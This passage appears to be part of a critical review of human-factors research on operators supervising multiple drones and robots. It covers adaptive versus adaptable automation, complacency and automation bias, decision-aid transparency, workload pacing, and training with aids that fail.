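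A fast response does not rule out complacency either, because complacency can take time to develop, and a participant who has used a play for an hour has had little opportunity to learn to trust it too much. The 2010 result is good evidence that plays need not slow people down when they first encounter an event that no play suits, but much weaker evidence about an operator who has seen the same plays work every day for a year.

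### A later test with unexpected events

Sadler, Lachter and colleagues (2024) ran an exploratory simulation in which one remote operator supervised several small drones monitoring a wildfire, either with or without a software assistant designed to work as the operator's teammate. They included unexpected events of low and high complexity to examine whether the assistant's value depended on the complexity of the event.

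The experiment tested an assistant rather than plays, and a complex event is not necessarily a misfit, so it did not repeat the earlier work on misfit events. Losing two drones at once may be complicated, but a play written for that situation could handle it. A driver leaving a truck is a simple event that the "follow" play handles badly. An experiment that varied complexity and fit separately could show whether operators struggle because a situation is complicated or because their plays do not suit it.

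## Situation awareness and complacency under fixed and changeable automation

The 2010 experiment on misfit events timed operators' responses, but response times do not show what operators were watching beforehand. Researchers can find this out during a mission in two ways that, unlike SAGAT, do not require freezing the simulation.

In a change-detection task, an icon on the operator's map moves or appears without warning, and the operator presses a key after noticing it. At the depot, the truck's icon might jump two squares closer to the fence while the operator reads a message. People often miss such changes, especially when something else on the screen flashes at the same moment. Psychologists call this change blindness. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) cites an experiment in which people using a military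 map display detected 79% of changes in an icon's position normally, but only 37% when a distracting event, such as a window closing, coincided with the change.

The other way to measure situation awareness is to put questions in the operator's ordinary radio traffic, such as whether there are enemy troops in a certain sector. These questions can test whether operators understand the situation, while change detection covers only the first part of situation awareness, knowing what is happening, because a participant presses the same key whichever icon moved and need not know what the move means. A short mission has room for only a few questions, though, and an operator who guesses "yes" or "no" will get about half of them right.

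Parasuraman and colleagues first tried both measures without automation. Sixteen people supervised one uncrewed aircraft and one ground vehicle in five-minute missions. They identified targets in the aircraft's images, restarted or rerouted the ground vehicle when it stopped, and acknowledged radio messages containing their own call sign. Eight icons moved during each mission. Participants noticed 35% of the moves that occurred while they were working on the aircraft's images, but only 13% of those that coincided with a flashing signal from the ground vehicle. When the number of targets rose from 10 to 20, detection during the image work fell from 42% to 28%. Participants answered an average of 2.67 out of four questions correctly, and this score did not change significantly with mission difficulty.

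Change detection was thus the more sensitive measure of a busy operator's awareness. However, Parasuraman and colleagues report only the share of moves that participants noticed, not how often they pressed the key when nothing had moved. A person who presses freely will score better than one who waits to be sure, even if both see the same amount.

### An aid that came on when operators missed changes

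In the main experiment, another sixteen people did the same work under three conditions. In the manual condition, they identified all the targets themselves. In the fixed condition, recognition software took over target identification halfway through every mission. In the adaptive condition, the computer switched the software on at the halfway point only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four icon moves. Participants still had to monitor the software's results, because they had to choose the best route for a platoon at the end of the mission.

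| Measure | Manual | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon moves noticed, second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions answered correctly, second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Time to acknowledge own call sign, second half | 1.51 s | 1.48 s | 1.27 s |
| Workload rating for the whole mission (0–100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The fixed aid nearly doubled the share of moves that participants noticed and significantly lowered their workload. This makes sense, since they no longer had to inspect each target in the six seconds before it vanished. The adaptive condition was significantly better than the fixed aid on every measure except the questions. Parasuraman and colleagues call the rise from 42.9% to 57.8% a 54% improvement in one place and 34% in another. Calculated from the averages, it is 35%, or about 15 percentage points.

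Parasuraman and colleagues attribute the extra benefit to giving help only to people who need it, when they need it. But the software came on in 60 of the 64 missions in the adaptive condition, including all the high-load missions and all but four of the low-load ones. In those 60 missions, participants received the same aid at the same time as in the fixed condition. Even if people had noticed every move in the other four missions, and none in the matching missions with the fixed aid, the average would have risen by only about six points. The researchers also got the same statistical results when they left out the participants whose software had stayed off.

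Other explanations for the difference are hard to identify. In both conditions, an announcement told participants when the software was available, so a change should have been equally surprising. The researchers also varied the order of the missions between participants. The difference could still be due to chance. The workload ratings and radio responses show the same pattern, but they are weaker confirmation than they seem because they come from the same sixteen people. The benefit of automating target identification is credible, but the further benefit of an adaptive trigger needs independent replication.

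The trigger was also unreliable at identifying who needed help. Someone who notices one move in four on average will still notice at least two of any four about 26% of the time, so the software would sometimes stay off for a person who needed it. Chance also affects the "leveling" of performance that Parasuraman and colleagues attribute to adaptive automation. Three participants did well enough in the first half of a low-load mission to go without the software, and the other thirteen caught up with them in the second half. Some of this catching up would have happened anyway, because people picked for a high score on four events tend to score closer to the average on the next four.

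The question scores also need to be read with caution. Participants in the manual condition got 29.7% right, well below what guessing would produce, so they probably left many questions unanswered and the researchers counted these as wrong. If so, the scores don't distinguish operators who didn't know the answer from those who were too busy to give it, and part of the improvement with automation came from having time to reply.

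### Whether a change of level restores attention

Gloria Calhoun and her colleagues at the US Air Force Research Laboratory developed a more flexible trigger, which could raise or lower the level of automation repeatedly during a mission. In the simulation they used, one person supervises several drones while assigning tasks, changing routes and analysing images. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises these experiments.

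In the first experiment, published in 2011, the software adjusted how much of the image analysis it did according to the participant's performance on five types of task. Participants did better on the image task and on others than with a constant level of automation. They also preferred the adjustable level and felt it reduced their workload. However, the level rose more often than it fell, so participants tended to stay at high levels, where the researchers expected more complacency. For the next experiment, published in 2012, the researchers made it easier for the level to fall than to rise. Participants then spent more time at lower levels and still analysed images faster and more accurately than with a constant level.

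This kind of trigger depends on the operator's performance, which the automation itself improves. If an operator starts doing well after the software takes over half the work, the system cannot easily distinguish recovery from the effect of the help. The Air Force researchers could adjust the thresholds, but this does not separate the two. Although they expected lower levels of automation to reduce complacency, neither experiment, as Ruff and Calhoun summarise it, measured whether participants checked the automation more.

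The improvement might also have come from the change itself, whatever its timing, because a person who has been doing the same thing for ten minutes may become more alert when the task changes. *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues, 2013) tested this with 24 participants in two groups. For one group, the level of automation changed with performance. For the other, it changed after set amounts of time, about as often as it had in an earlier experiment with the performance-based trigger. The two groups did not differ significantly in performance.

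The experiment is too small to establish that any change in level helps, although its result appears to support that idea. With twelve people in each group, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference was at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. The level also changed significantly more often in the performance-based group, so the groups differed in more than the reason for the changes. No group had a constant level, so the comparison cannot show whether both kinds of change helped or neither did. Ruff and colleagues recommend a yoked design, in which each person in one group triggers changes and a partner in the other group gets the same changes at the same moments.

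Parasuraman and colleagues' 2009 experiment comes close to such a design by accident, because the fixed and adaptive conditions had the same change at the same time in nearly every mission. A boost to attention from the change itself therefore cannot explain why people did better in the adaptive condition. Such a boost could partly explain why people did better in both automated conditions than under manual control, where no change or announcement interrupted the work halfway through.

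The rule that triggers adaptive automation can affect how operators experience it even when performance stays the same. *Evaluation of an Adaptive Automation Trigger Based on Task Performance* (Crystal Miller, 2013; not the Miller who worked on Playbook) used the same drone simulation to compare a trigger that gave more weight to high-priority tasks with one that treated all tasks equally. Overall performance did not differ significantly, but participants with the weighted trigger were significantly less surprised by what the automation did. They also tended to find that the changes matched their own performance better.

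Predictability is useful because an operator who cannot predict the system has to spend some attention working out what it is doing. *Teaming with Technology*, a 2025 meta-analysis of industrial work, offers some support for this, linking opaque or poorly timed switching to loss of trust and an overly narrow focus of attention. It did not cover vehicle control, however, and factory workers can usually see the machine whose behaviour has changed, while drone operators cannot.

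### Operators who set the level themselves

An adaptable system removes the surprise because the operator makes every change. Kidwell and others (2012) compared this with adaptive automation in the Air Force simulation. Every participant did some trials in which they could change the level of automation for image analysis whenever they liked, and others in which the software changed it according to their performance.

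Participants reported higher workload when they set the level of automation themselves, but they were also more confident in their decisions and detected more changes. Ruff and Calhoun describe the advantage in change detection as slight. Participants also took slightly longer to analyse images with the adaptable system, which Ruff and Calhoun attribute to the work of managing the level. This is the decision overhead that the RoboFlag researchers looked for, though here the decision was how much to automate a single task. Noticing a few more events is probably worth slower image analysis for someone guarding a depot, but probably not for someone with a backlog of a thousand photographs.

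Ruff and Calhoun suggest that delegating may keep operators "in-the-loop" and alert to unexpected events. This is plausible, since an operator deciding whether to hand over the images must first consider how busy they are and what else is going on. But the experiment measured change detection, and engagement is only one possible reason it improved.

Another possible explanation is that participants with a free choice chose different levels from those the software would have set. At the highest level, the software acted unless the participant vetoed its recommendation, while at a medium level it waited for their consent. Someone who left the task at the highest level would have had more time to watch for changes, even if choosing the level had not made them more alert. A yoked design could test this as well. If one participant chose the levels and a partner received the same levels at the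 same times, any remaining difference between them would have to come from the choosing.

The common argument for adaptable automation assumes both that choosing the level keeps operators engaged and that engaged operators do not become complacent. Kidwell and others' results lend some support to the claim about engagement, if better change detection is a sign of it. They are not evidence about complacency, because noticing that an icon has moved is different from checking whether the software has labelled a photograph correctly. An operator could detect more changes on the map because they have stopped checking the photographs.

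Engagement may also improve only some parts of awareness. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) cites a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris in which an intermediate level of automation improved people's perception of the current situation compared with a higher level, but not their understanding of it. If choosing the level has the same limited effect, the depot's operator would see that the truck had moved but not realise where it was going.

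Researchers can test the claim about complacency only if the automation makes mistakes. The Air Force researchers let it make them in another series of experiments with the same simulation, in which software helped participants assign tasks to drones and then plan the new routes. When the routing software did most of the work, participants became complacent and, for example, missed a routing error that came after a series of correct plans. At the lower level of automation, where participants made more of the selections themselves, the software's reliability affected their performance less. Ruff and Calhoun conclude that people who are more engaged in a task depend less on the automation being right.

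That is the best evidence here that engagement protects against complacency. However, the researchers set the automation levels, so operators were engaged because they did more of the task by hand, not because they chose how to do it. An operator who spends two seconds choosing full automation and then leaves it alone may be no more involved in planning routes than one who had no choice.

In an early experiment in the series, participants took longer to choose routes when automation was high, because they spent time checking suggestions from a decision aid they knew could be wrong. Participants can therefore check the same software too little in one experiment and so much in another that it saves no time.

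Frequent changes may also confuse operators. In the routing experiments, people did better when the assignment and routing tasks had similar levels of automation than when one was high and the other low. The researchers suspect that with mixed levels, participants lost track of which steps the software was handling. An operator who changes the level of only one task could create the same problem, though presumably less often than an adaptive system that changes levels without being asked.

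### Wrong advice from an aid that is usually right

Rovira and others (2007) studied how the reliability of automation affects people's decisions. Participants looked at a simulated battlefield, identified the most dangerous enemy unit and chose a friendly unit to engage it. The experiment did not involve uncrewed vehicles. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* describes the experiment in detail.

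Participants worked with one of four aids. Information automation listed possible pairings of enemy and friendly units with relevant facts, such as the distances between them, and left the choice to the participant. The other three aids were forms of decision automation, which ranked the pairings and showed either the full list, the top three or only the best one. The recommendations were correct either 80% or 60% of the time.

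Correct advice made decisions faster and more accurate, and accuracy improved more the further the aid narrowed the choice. When the advice was wrong, accuracy dropped sharply with all three forms of decision automation, but not with information automation. The drop was greater with the more reliable aid. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo call this a paradox of imperfect automation, since people have little reason to expect an error from an aid that is rarely wrong.

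An earlier experiment by Crocoll and Coury (1990) had a similar result. Participants identified and engaged aircraft with an imperfect aid, and its mistakes hurt their performance more when it recommended an identification than when it only supplied information about the target's status. This is probably because people who receive only information still have to compare the options, so they have a chance to notice when something is wrong.

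It does not follow that people rely too much on the more reliable aid overall. Suppose, using invented figures, that an operator without help chooses correctly 80% of the time. With an aid that is right in 80% of cases, the operator chooses correctly 95% of the time when the aid is right and 40% when it is wrong. The average is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40% = 84%,

so the operator does better with the aid despite the terrible results when it fails. An operator with a 60% reliable aid might be more sceptical and choose correctly 90% of the time when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. That operator averages 78%, which is worse than having no aid, although the individual failures are much milder. Measuring only what happens when the aid is wrong would lead a designer to prefer the worse system.

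The average is misleading, though, when the aid fails in the cases that matter most. Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012) describe planning algorithms as notoriously brittle, and they may fail during the one real attack in a year of false alarms. This is a good reason to follow the 2007 recommendation to automate the gathering and analysis of information heavily, but to keep people substantially involved in high-risk decisions unless the software is perfectly reliable.

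Strictly speaking, Rovira and others' main result concerns automation bias, although complacency may have caused it. Someone could also make the same mistake after checking the aid's recommendation, finding the facts unclear and deciding to trust an aid that has been right four times out of five. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to record what participants looked at before they decided.

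The experiment did not test either of the two claims about adaptable automation, because participants could not change what the aid did. It does suggest a possible risk in letting operators choose the level of automation. Decision automation that offers only the best answer is the most attractive setting for a busy operator because it gives the fastest and most accurate results as long as it works. Operators who choose it after a series of correct recommendations may become more prone to automation bias.

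### Explaining the reasons for a recommendation

A designer can also tell operators why the software recommends something, instead of giving them more of the work. Wright and colleagues tested this with RoboLeader, the software agent that had helped participants surround a truck in the 2011 pursuit. This time, each participant supervised a convoy of their own crewed vehicle, a drone and a ground robot. RoboLeader suggested route changes, some of them wrong, and the participant had to accept or reject each one.

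One group saw only the agent's recommendation, a second also saw its reasoning, and a third saw the reasoning plus additional information that turned out to be ambiguous. The researchers measured complacent behaviour mainly by how often people accepted a wrong recommendation.

In the first experiment, the map showed possible events along the convoy's current route, but nothing about the alternative that RoboLeader proposed. Seeing the agent's reasoning reduced complacent behaviour. Adding ambiguous information increased it again, and participants performed worse and were worse at judging when to trust the agent. People who could not tell what the extra details implied may have found it easiest to leave the decision to the software.

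The second experiment was the same except that the map also showed possible events along the proposed route. Access to the reasoning now had little effect on complacent behaviour, perhaps because participants could compare the two routes for themselves and needed less help from the agent. The ambiguous details again seemed to encourage complacency, as participants who received them performed worse and decided faster, whereas someone who was confused but trying to work out the answer would normally take longer.

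The contrast between the experiments matters for designers of drone interfaces. If the depot's software recommends sending a drone along the southern road, a reason such as "northern road blocked" helps an operator who can see only one road. An operator who can see both on the map gains much less from it and may be better off without another message to read.

Wrong acceptances are still an indirect measure of complacency. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies had not established whether people accept an agent's suggestions because they have become detached from the task or because they realise they know too little to overrule it. The second reason is sensible and calls for a different remedy, better information about the routes. In the first experiment, participants had no information of their own about the proposed route, so they may have wrongly accepted at least some suggestions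 for this reason.

Explanations might also keep operators engaged by giving them something to evaluate. However, Wright and colleagues assigned each participant a fixed level of explanation, so their experiments cannot show whether people benefit from choosing the level themselves.

In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) let people in an uncrewed-vehicle control task choose how much information a decision aid gave them about its advice. They found that people used the automation more accurately when it was more transparent, but that choosing the amount themselves made them no more accurate than a fixed setting did.

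Of these experiments, the 2025 one by Tatasciore and colleagues comes closest to testing whether choosing prevents misplaced reliance, and the choice did not help. It compared operator-chosen transparency with a fixed setting. The result does not contradict Kidwell and others, who let operators choose how much work the software did, compared this with levels set by the system, and measured whether operators noticed changes on the map. But if choosing alone made people check automation more carefully, accuracy would probably have improved somewhat in the 2025 experiment too.

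Letting operators adjust the automation may not help, partly because the amount of control they want does not necessarily match the amount they need, as Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018) warn in *Calibrating Adaptable Automation To Individuals*. An operator who trusts an aid too much has little reason to ask for an explanation of its advice, and one who is too busy to check the advice may turn explanations off to save time. For these operators, showing the reasons by default is likely to be safer than offering them as an option.

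## Experiments that vary the pace of work

Experimenters tend to use "load" for several different things that can make an operator too busy to check the software's advice. It can mean the number of vehicles, such as when one person at the depot supervises twelve drones instead of six. It can mean the event rate, such as when trucks arrive every five minutes instead of every hour. It can mean the time allowed per decision, which might fall from three minutes to thirty seconds if the trucks come out of a wood close to the fence. It can also mean unpredictability, when nobody can foresee when or where the trucks will turn up. Twelve drones along a quiet fence may be less work than six drones with a truck every five minutes.

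The experiments described so far changed different kinds of load. In the larger RoboFlag games, the event rate probably rose along with the number of robots, whereas Fern and colleagues added drones without adding events. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser raised the event rate but not the number of vehicles, and the 2003 RoboFlag experiment varied unpredictability. A series of experiments at MIT kept the number of vehicles at four and varied the pace of work.

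### Four drones at two tempos

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on half-hour bombing missions. The drones flew themselves along planned routes to 19 targets. Each target had a 10-second window for arming the weapon, then a 20-second window for firing it. The plan changed during the mission when a new target or danger area appeared, headquarters called off an attack, or a drone developed a fault and had to go home. The slow session had 7 such changes and the fast one had 13.

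The fast session had six more changes than the slow one, a modest addition given that the 19 targets alone required 38 orders to arm or fire in either session. But the changes came one at a time in the slow session, while two or three sometimes came within a minute in the fast session, which left less time for each. The changes were also unexpected, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of event rate, decision time and unpredictability.

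Three people used each of four kinds of decision support. The simplest was a table of each drone's schedule. The second showed the same information as a coloured timeline. The third used the timeline too, but also highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once and suggested how to avoid them. In the fourth, management by exception, the software gave the operator up to 30 seconds' notice before arming and firing, and went ahead unless the operator vetoed the action. Mitchell and colleagues call the table "manual", but nobody steered the drones by hand in any condition.

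In the slow session, the four groups' scores did not differ significantly. Scores were lower in the fast session (p = 0.001), where the groups compared as follows:

| Support | Score, fast session | Awareness, fast session | Rated workload, slow to fast | Replies to messages, both sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | not significantly below exception | intermediate | no significant change | slowest |
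| Timeline | not significantly below exception | not significantly below exception | rose | fastest |
| Timeline with advice | lowest, significantly below exception | lowest, significantly below exception | rose to the highest of the four | faster than table |
| Management by exception | highest | highest | rose | not significantly faster than table |

Each row is based on three people, so one unusually good or bad operator could change it. Mitchell and colleagues also found no significant interaction between tempo and support, so they did not establish that a faster pace changes which kind of support is best, although the scores suggest it. In a later article on the same experiment, *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell write that operators with advice did worse than all three other groups in the fast session, but the 2005 report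 gives a significant difference only between operators with advice and those with management by exception.

People with the table reported about the same workload at both tempos, probably because they had to keep scanning it for changes even when little was happening. With management by exception, the software did most of the routine work, yet people were not significantly quicker to answer messages than those with the table. Mitchell and colleagues suspect that people using management by exception had to work harder to keep track of actions they did not carry out themselves.

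### What management by exception gained and risked

Management by exception did well mainly because the software reliably carried out the planned attacks, which left the operator free to handle unplanned changes. With the other kinds of support, an operator who was rerouting one drone could easily miss another drone's 30-second window to fire. Under management by exception, drones spent significantly less time waiting for the operator's attention than with the table, and somewhat less than with the other two kinds of support.

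The awareness result is weaker than it looks. Mitchell and colleagues scored awareness from mission events, and one of their four indicators was how long drones loitered at targets because the operator had lost track of them. Few drones loiter if the software fires on time, so the automation may have raised the operators' scores without improving their awareness. The researchers also asked each participant 12 questions in every session, but dropped this measure because it disagreed with the observers' scores. Cummings and Mitchell later attributed the awareness results to those questions, but their p-values are the same as those in the 2005 report for the observers' scores, so the two publications do not independently confirm the result.

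The main danger was that an operator would attack a target after headquarters had called off the attack. Operators did this once in the slow sessions and seven times in the fast ones. If everyone had the intended number of opportunities to make this error, two in the slow session and three in the fast one, the error rate rose from about 4% to 19%. Operators made more of these errors with the table and with management by exception than with the other two kinds of support, but there were far too few errors to rank the four.

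Management by exception is still a particular worry, because an operator who overlooks the message and does nothing will destroy the wrong target. With the other kinds of support, the operator also has to arm and fire, which gives them another chance to notice the mistake. Even so, Mitchell and colleagues report the most wrong attacks among people with the table, who may have been working through their orders too automatically.

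Mitchell and colleagues attribute the errors under management by exception to complacency, but some of the operators' behaviour suggests otherwise. In eight of the 13 cases where operators correctly stopped an attack, they removed the target from the drone's plan instead of pressing the veto button, although this took more steps. They evidently understood that the plan was out of date. The operators who missed a cancelled attack may have failed to check or been busy with something else.

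The scoring also penalized these errors lightly. A wrong attack lost 45 points, as much as an average target was worth. The targets alone were worth about 855 points, so a participant could bomb a friendly site and lose only about 5% of the score. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that management by exception may not be feasible for releasing weapons, despite its good overall performance, but may suit missions such as reconnaissance, where a wrong action does less harm.

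### Advice that created more work

The poor results with advice surprised the researchers, who had expected advice to relieve overloaded operators. The researchers trace the problem to a button for asking headquarters to postpone an attack. A request made 15 minutes ahead was almost certain to succeed, while one made at the last moment was certain to fail. Operators with advice used the button more than the others. They saw highlighted trouble far ahead on the timeline and tried to fix it, often while a drone needed their immediate attention.

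Postponing one attack could also cause trouble later. If drones one and two are both due to fire at 12:10, moving drone two's attack to 12:12 removes the clash but may make that drone late for its next target. The software suggested changes that resolved one conflict without checking the rest of the schedule. It also did not show that its predictions for the next five minutes were much more reliable than those for 10 or 15 minutes ahead, and busy operators treated all the predictions alike.

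The support seems to have led operators to make additional choices, which raises the task tempo even if each choice takes no longer. This extra work did little harm in the slow session, where operators had time to recover. It is a different form of decision overhead from the one measured in RoboFlag, where the question was whether having more options slowed each choice.

The result does not show that all intermediate levels of automation work poorly. Cummings and Mitchell cite a 2002 experiment by Ruff and others in which operators of up to four drones did best when the software acted after getting their consent, although a 2004 follow-up found no such advantage. Mitchell and colleagues treat their advice condition as the closest equivalent to acting with consent, but their operators had to carry out the suggestions themselves. Consent also worked better than advice in the 2022 simulation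 with four drones. Mitchell and colleagues warn that their poor results may be specific to how they designed the advice.

### Drones that waited because nobody noticed

On average, at least one drone was waiting for the operator for almost six minutes of each half-hour session. Mitchell and colleagues divided the waiting into three parts: time when the operator was working on the waiting drone, time when it was queueing while the operator finished with another drone, and everything else, which they classed as waiting caused by a lack of awareness. Lack of awareness made up 63% of the total in the slow sessions and 72% in the fast ones, while queueing made up only 5% and 11%.

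The earlier calculation of busy time and queues explains only a small part of what went wrong here. It assumes that operators turn to a waiting vehicle as soon as they are free, but these operators often did not realise that one was waiting, and shortening each command would not have helped with that.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the number of vehicles one person can supervise will always be limited, however autonomous the vehicles are, because people have to stay aware of events. That may be true, but the experiment never varied the number of vehicles. Unawareness also probably didn't cause all the waiting in the largest category. One overloaded operator gave up on a drone's remaining targets and left it circling for more than seven minutes while two others stayed close to their planned routes. Neglecting that drone may have been a sensible decision. Better alerts might also remove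 some of the waiting, as they did in the maze experiment by Goodrich and colleagues.

Cummings and Mitchell compare that operator, who missed three targets, with another who tried to look after all four drones and missed six. They conclude that overloaded operators do better when they concentrate on fewer vehicles for a while. The advice is plausible, but two illustrative sessions are weak evidence, and the operator who missed six may have been in worse trouble to begin with.

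### How often software should ask for a decision

Software can also set the pace by how often it prompts the operator. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, tested this with an automated planner that drew up schedules for three aircraft and a boat. The vehicles searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. Thirty-three people took part in three ten-minute sessions. The planner prompted them to compare a new schedule with the current one every 30 seconds in one session, every 45 in another and every 120 in the third, or about 20, 13 and 5 times per session.

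The vehicles followed the last approved plan if the operator ignored a prompt, and the operator could ask for a new plan at any time. More frequent prompts did not make the mission itself busier. This comparison mainly varies the frequency of prompts, so it is cleaner than the one between Mitchell and colleagues' two tempos.

Rapid replanning raised operators' workload and lowered the performance of the whole system. Apparently, this was because operators spent time comparing schedules instead of searching for and identifying targets, and the lost time hurt performance more than the newer information in each schedule helped.

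At least a third of the operators did not keep to the planner's timing. Those who ignored its prompts and replanned rapidly when they chose had a higher workload and worse results than those who followed it. Cummings and colleagues take this as evidence that operators should agree with the automation about when to replan. But the operators chose for themselves whether to follow the prompts, and some may have replanned more often because their mission was already going badly.

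A follow-up study, *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012), let 29 people use an on-screen dial to set the interval between prompts anywhere from 1 to 360 seconds, or turn the prompts off. Each person did three 15-minute sessions, one starting with the interval at 30 seconds, one at 45 and one at 120.

| Starting interval | Median interval over the session | People who never changed it |
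|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 30 s | 12 of 29 |
| 45 s | 45 s | 13 of 29 |
| 120 s | 93 s | 8 of 29 |

Operators changed the setting in 62% of sessions, but the interval they started with still strongly influenced the ones they chose. System performance was again significantly worse in sessions that began with more frequent prompts, as in the 2010 result, though both results come from the same laboratory and simulator. The starting interval would have made little difference if operators had simply moved to the one that suited them, so a designer who lets them adjust the pace should still choose the initial setting carefully. These results favour starting with infrequent prompts.

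### Four hours with very little to do

When prompted to replan every 120 seconds, people tended to do so sooner, even those who otherwise followed the software's prompts. In *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, Hart (2010) took this as a sign that people find it hard to stay idle, and tested what happens when they have far less to do. She slowed the vehicles in the same simulator to a tenth of their speed, so that crossing the map took almost an hour. People had four targets to find in four hours, compared with ten in ten minutes before, and the targets appeared at least an hour apart. The planner prompted each person every 10, 20 or 30 minutes.

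Participants worked three at a time in a mock control room, each on a separate mission, with snacks, magazines, phones and the internet at hand. Thirty of the 39 sessions produced complete data. The mission required people to be busy for an average of 1.87% of the time, or about four and a half minutes in four hours. They were busy for 11.4% of the time, or about 27 minutes, because they created extra searches, edited targets and replanned without being asked. Total busy time did not differ significantly among the three groups, although the 10-minute group had the most required work.

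Participants were idle for almost 90% of the time. They were distracted by things like phones, books and conversation for 44% of the mission, focused only on the mission for 34%, and divided their attention for the other 22%. Full attention declined over the first three hours and then levelled off. Hart's conclusion that people crave at least a moderate workload therefore goes too far. A $250 prize for the best performance may also have encouraged some of the extra work.

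Busier operators found and destroyed targets sooner, but their vehicles tracked targets less well. For each additional percentage point of time that operators were busy, vehicles tracked targets for about 0.64 percentage points less of the time. Hart suggests that the planner could handle tracking by itself and frequent intervention disrupted it, while searching depended more on the operator. Extra activity can therefore help or harm, depending on which task the operator takes over. These are correlations, however, and finding a target sooner also gives the operator more to do.

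Distraction did not always lead to a poor result. The person who came second spent about two hours of the mission in a political debate, but looked back at the screen about once every 86 seconds. That was frequent enough because the vehicles took most of an hour to cross the map. The same habit would have failed in Mitchell and colleagues' missions, where an operator could miss an entire attack window between two glances. Infrequent events are therefore easier to cope with when each one leaves plenty of time to respond.

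### Does performance follow an inverted U?

A common claim is that people perform best at a moderate workload and worse when they have too much or too little to do, so a graph of performance against workload forms an inverted U. The idea goes back to Yerkes and Dodson's 1908 work on arousal, and later writers replaced arousal with workload. If the claim is right, automation should help busy operators but could worsen the performance of idle ones by taking away what little they have to do.

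The MIT experiments support the idea that performance falls as an already heavy workload increases. Scores fell when changes to the plan came faster, and also when the planner prompted operators for decisions more often. Hart also cites research in which performance declined once supervisors were busy more than about 70% of the time.

There is no evidence that performance declines when operators have little to do. Hart had planned to compare groups that were busy 5%, 10% and 15% of the time, but all three settled near 11%, so she could neither confirm nor refute such a decline. Within that narrow range, her participants' scores varied widely and formed no inverted U. They did better than the people in the earlier ten-minute sessions in some respects and worse in others. Even a consistent difference would have been hard to interpret, because the missions also differed in length, vehicle speed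 and number of targets. The decline in attention over four hours could be due to time alone, since no group did a moderately busy mission of the same length.

Mitchell and colleagues used the inverted U to predict that awareness would be best with the timeline, with or without advice, because workload would stay moderate, while management by exception would leave people bored. Instead, awareness was highest with management by exception and lowest with advice. They explain that everybody was so busy that any reduction in workload helped. That may be correct, but unless researchers measure beforehand where people are on the curve, they can explain almost any result, including a failed prediction, by choosing a position afterward that fits.

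People also adjust their own workload, which makes the inverted U hard to test. Hart's participants added work when they had little to do, and some of the overloaded drone operators dropped a vehicle. Such adjustments could keep performance fairly steady over a wide range of tempos, until operators have nothing left to drop and performance falls sharply. A fair test would run the same long mission at several tempos and check how busy people actually were. Without such a test, the inverted U is a poor reason to give idle operators extra tasks, especially since Hart's busier participants disrupted tracking that the software did well by itself.

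## Operator training, practice and individual differences

Hart's busier participants may have disrupted the tracking because they had not learned which jobs to leave to the software. Beginners who have only plays need to know what each play does. Adding waypoints makes the interface more flexible, but beginners then also need to know where each play tends to fail, what the failure looks like, and when taking over is better than letting the play run.

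Learning about rare failures from experience takes a long time. If a play fails once in every 20 calls, someone who calls it ten times in training has only a 40% chance of seeing it fail, and would need 45 calls for a 90% chance. A person can easily finish a short training session believing that the plays always work and that the waypoints are unnecessary.

Training in the vehicle experiments tended to be short. Shankar and colleagues gave their volunteers ten minutes with the original RoboFlag display. Chen and colleagues trained theirs for about an hour with slides and exercises before the RoboLeader pursuit. The 2006 RoboFlag players had more practice, with 75 trials each, but they divided these among five interfaces.

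Short training puts interfaces that are harder to learn at a disadvantage, so these experiments may underestimate how much flexible interfaces could help experienced operators. This is a conjecture, because the RoboFlag and RoboLeader experiments compared interfaces or levels of automation and did not compare well-trained operators with beginners. Longer training might help people with a restricted interface just as much. Testing the conjecture would require varying both the interface and the amount of training to see whether the flexible interface's lead grows with practice.

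### Training with automation that fails

The evidence on what trainees should practise is better, although it comes from experiments without vehicles. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised the alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students first learned to find and manage faults by hand in a four-hour session. On another day they practised with the aid for an hour, then worked with it for 100 minutes.

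The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. During practice, the aid worked perfectly for half of them and missed two of the ten faults for the other half. In the test, it handled the first nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice that fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail.

When the aid overlooked another fault later in the test, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group had thus learned almost as much from one failure during the test as the second group had from the special training. The training mainly helped people the first time the aid failed. That is still valuable at the depot, because the first truck the software overlooks may be an important one.

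The last fault in the test came with a wrong diagnosis, and the training made no difference to whether students caught it. Across both groups, 74% ordered the wrong repair. Those who caught the mistake had checked 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, while those who missed it had checked 49%. But a fifth of the students who followed the wrong advice had just looked at every reading they needed to disprove it. Trainees evidently need to learn what the readings mean as well as to check them.

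Bahner and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment, from 2006, that had the opposite arrangement. Trainees who met wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been warned, but they did not monitor the system more closely while the aid was silent. A 2008 article, apparently on the same experiment, reports that the training significantly reduced complacency among the 24 participants but did not necessarily remove it.

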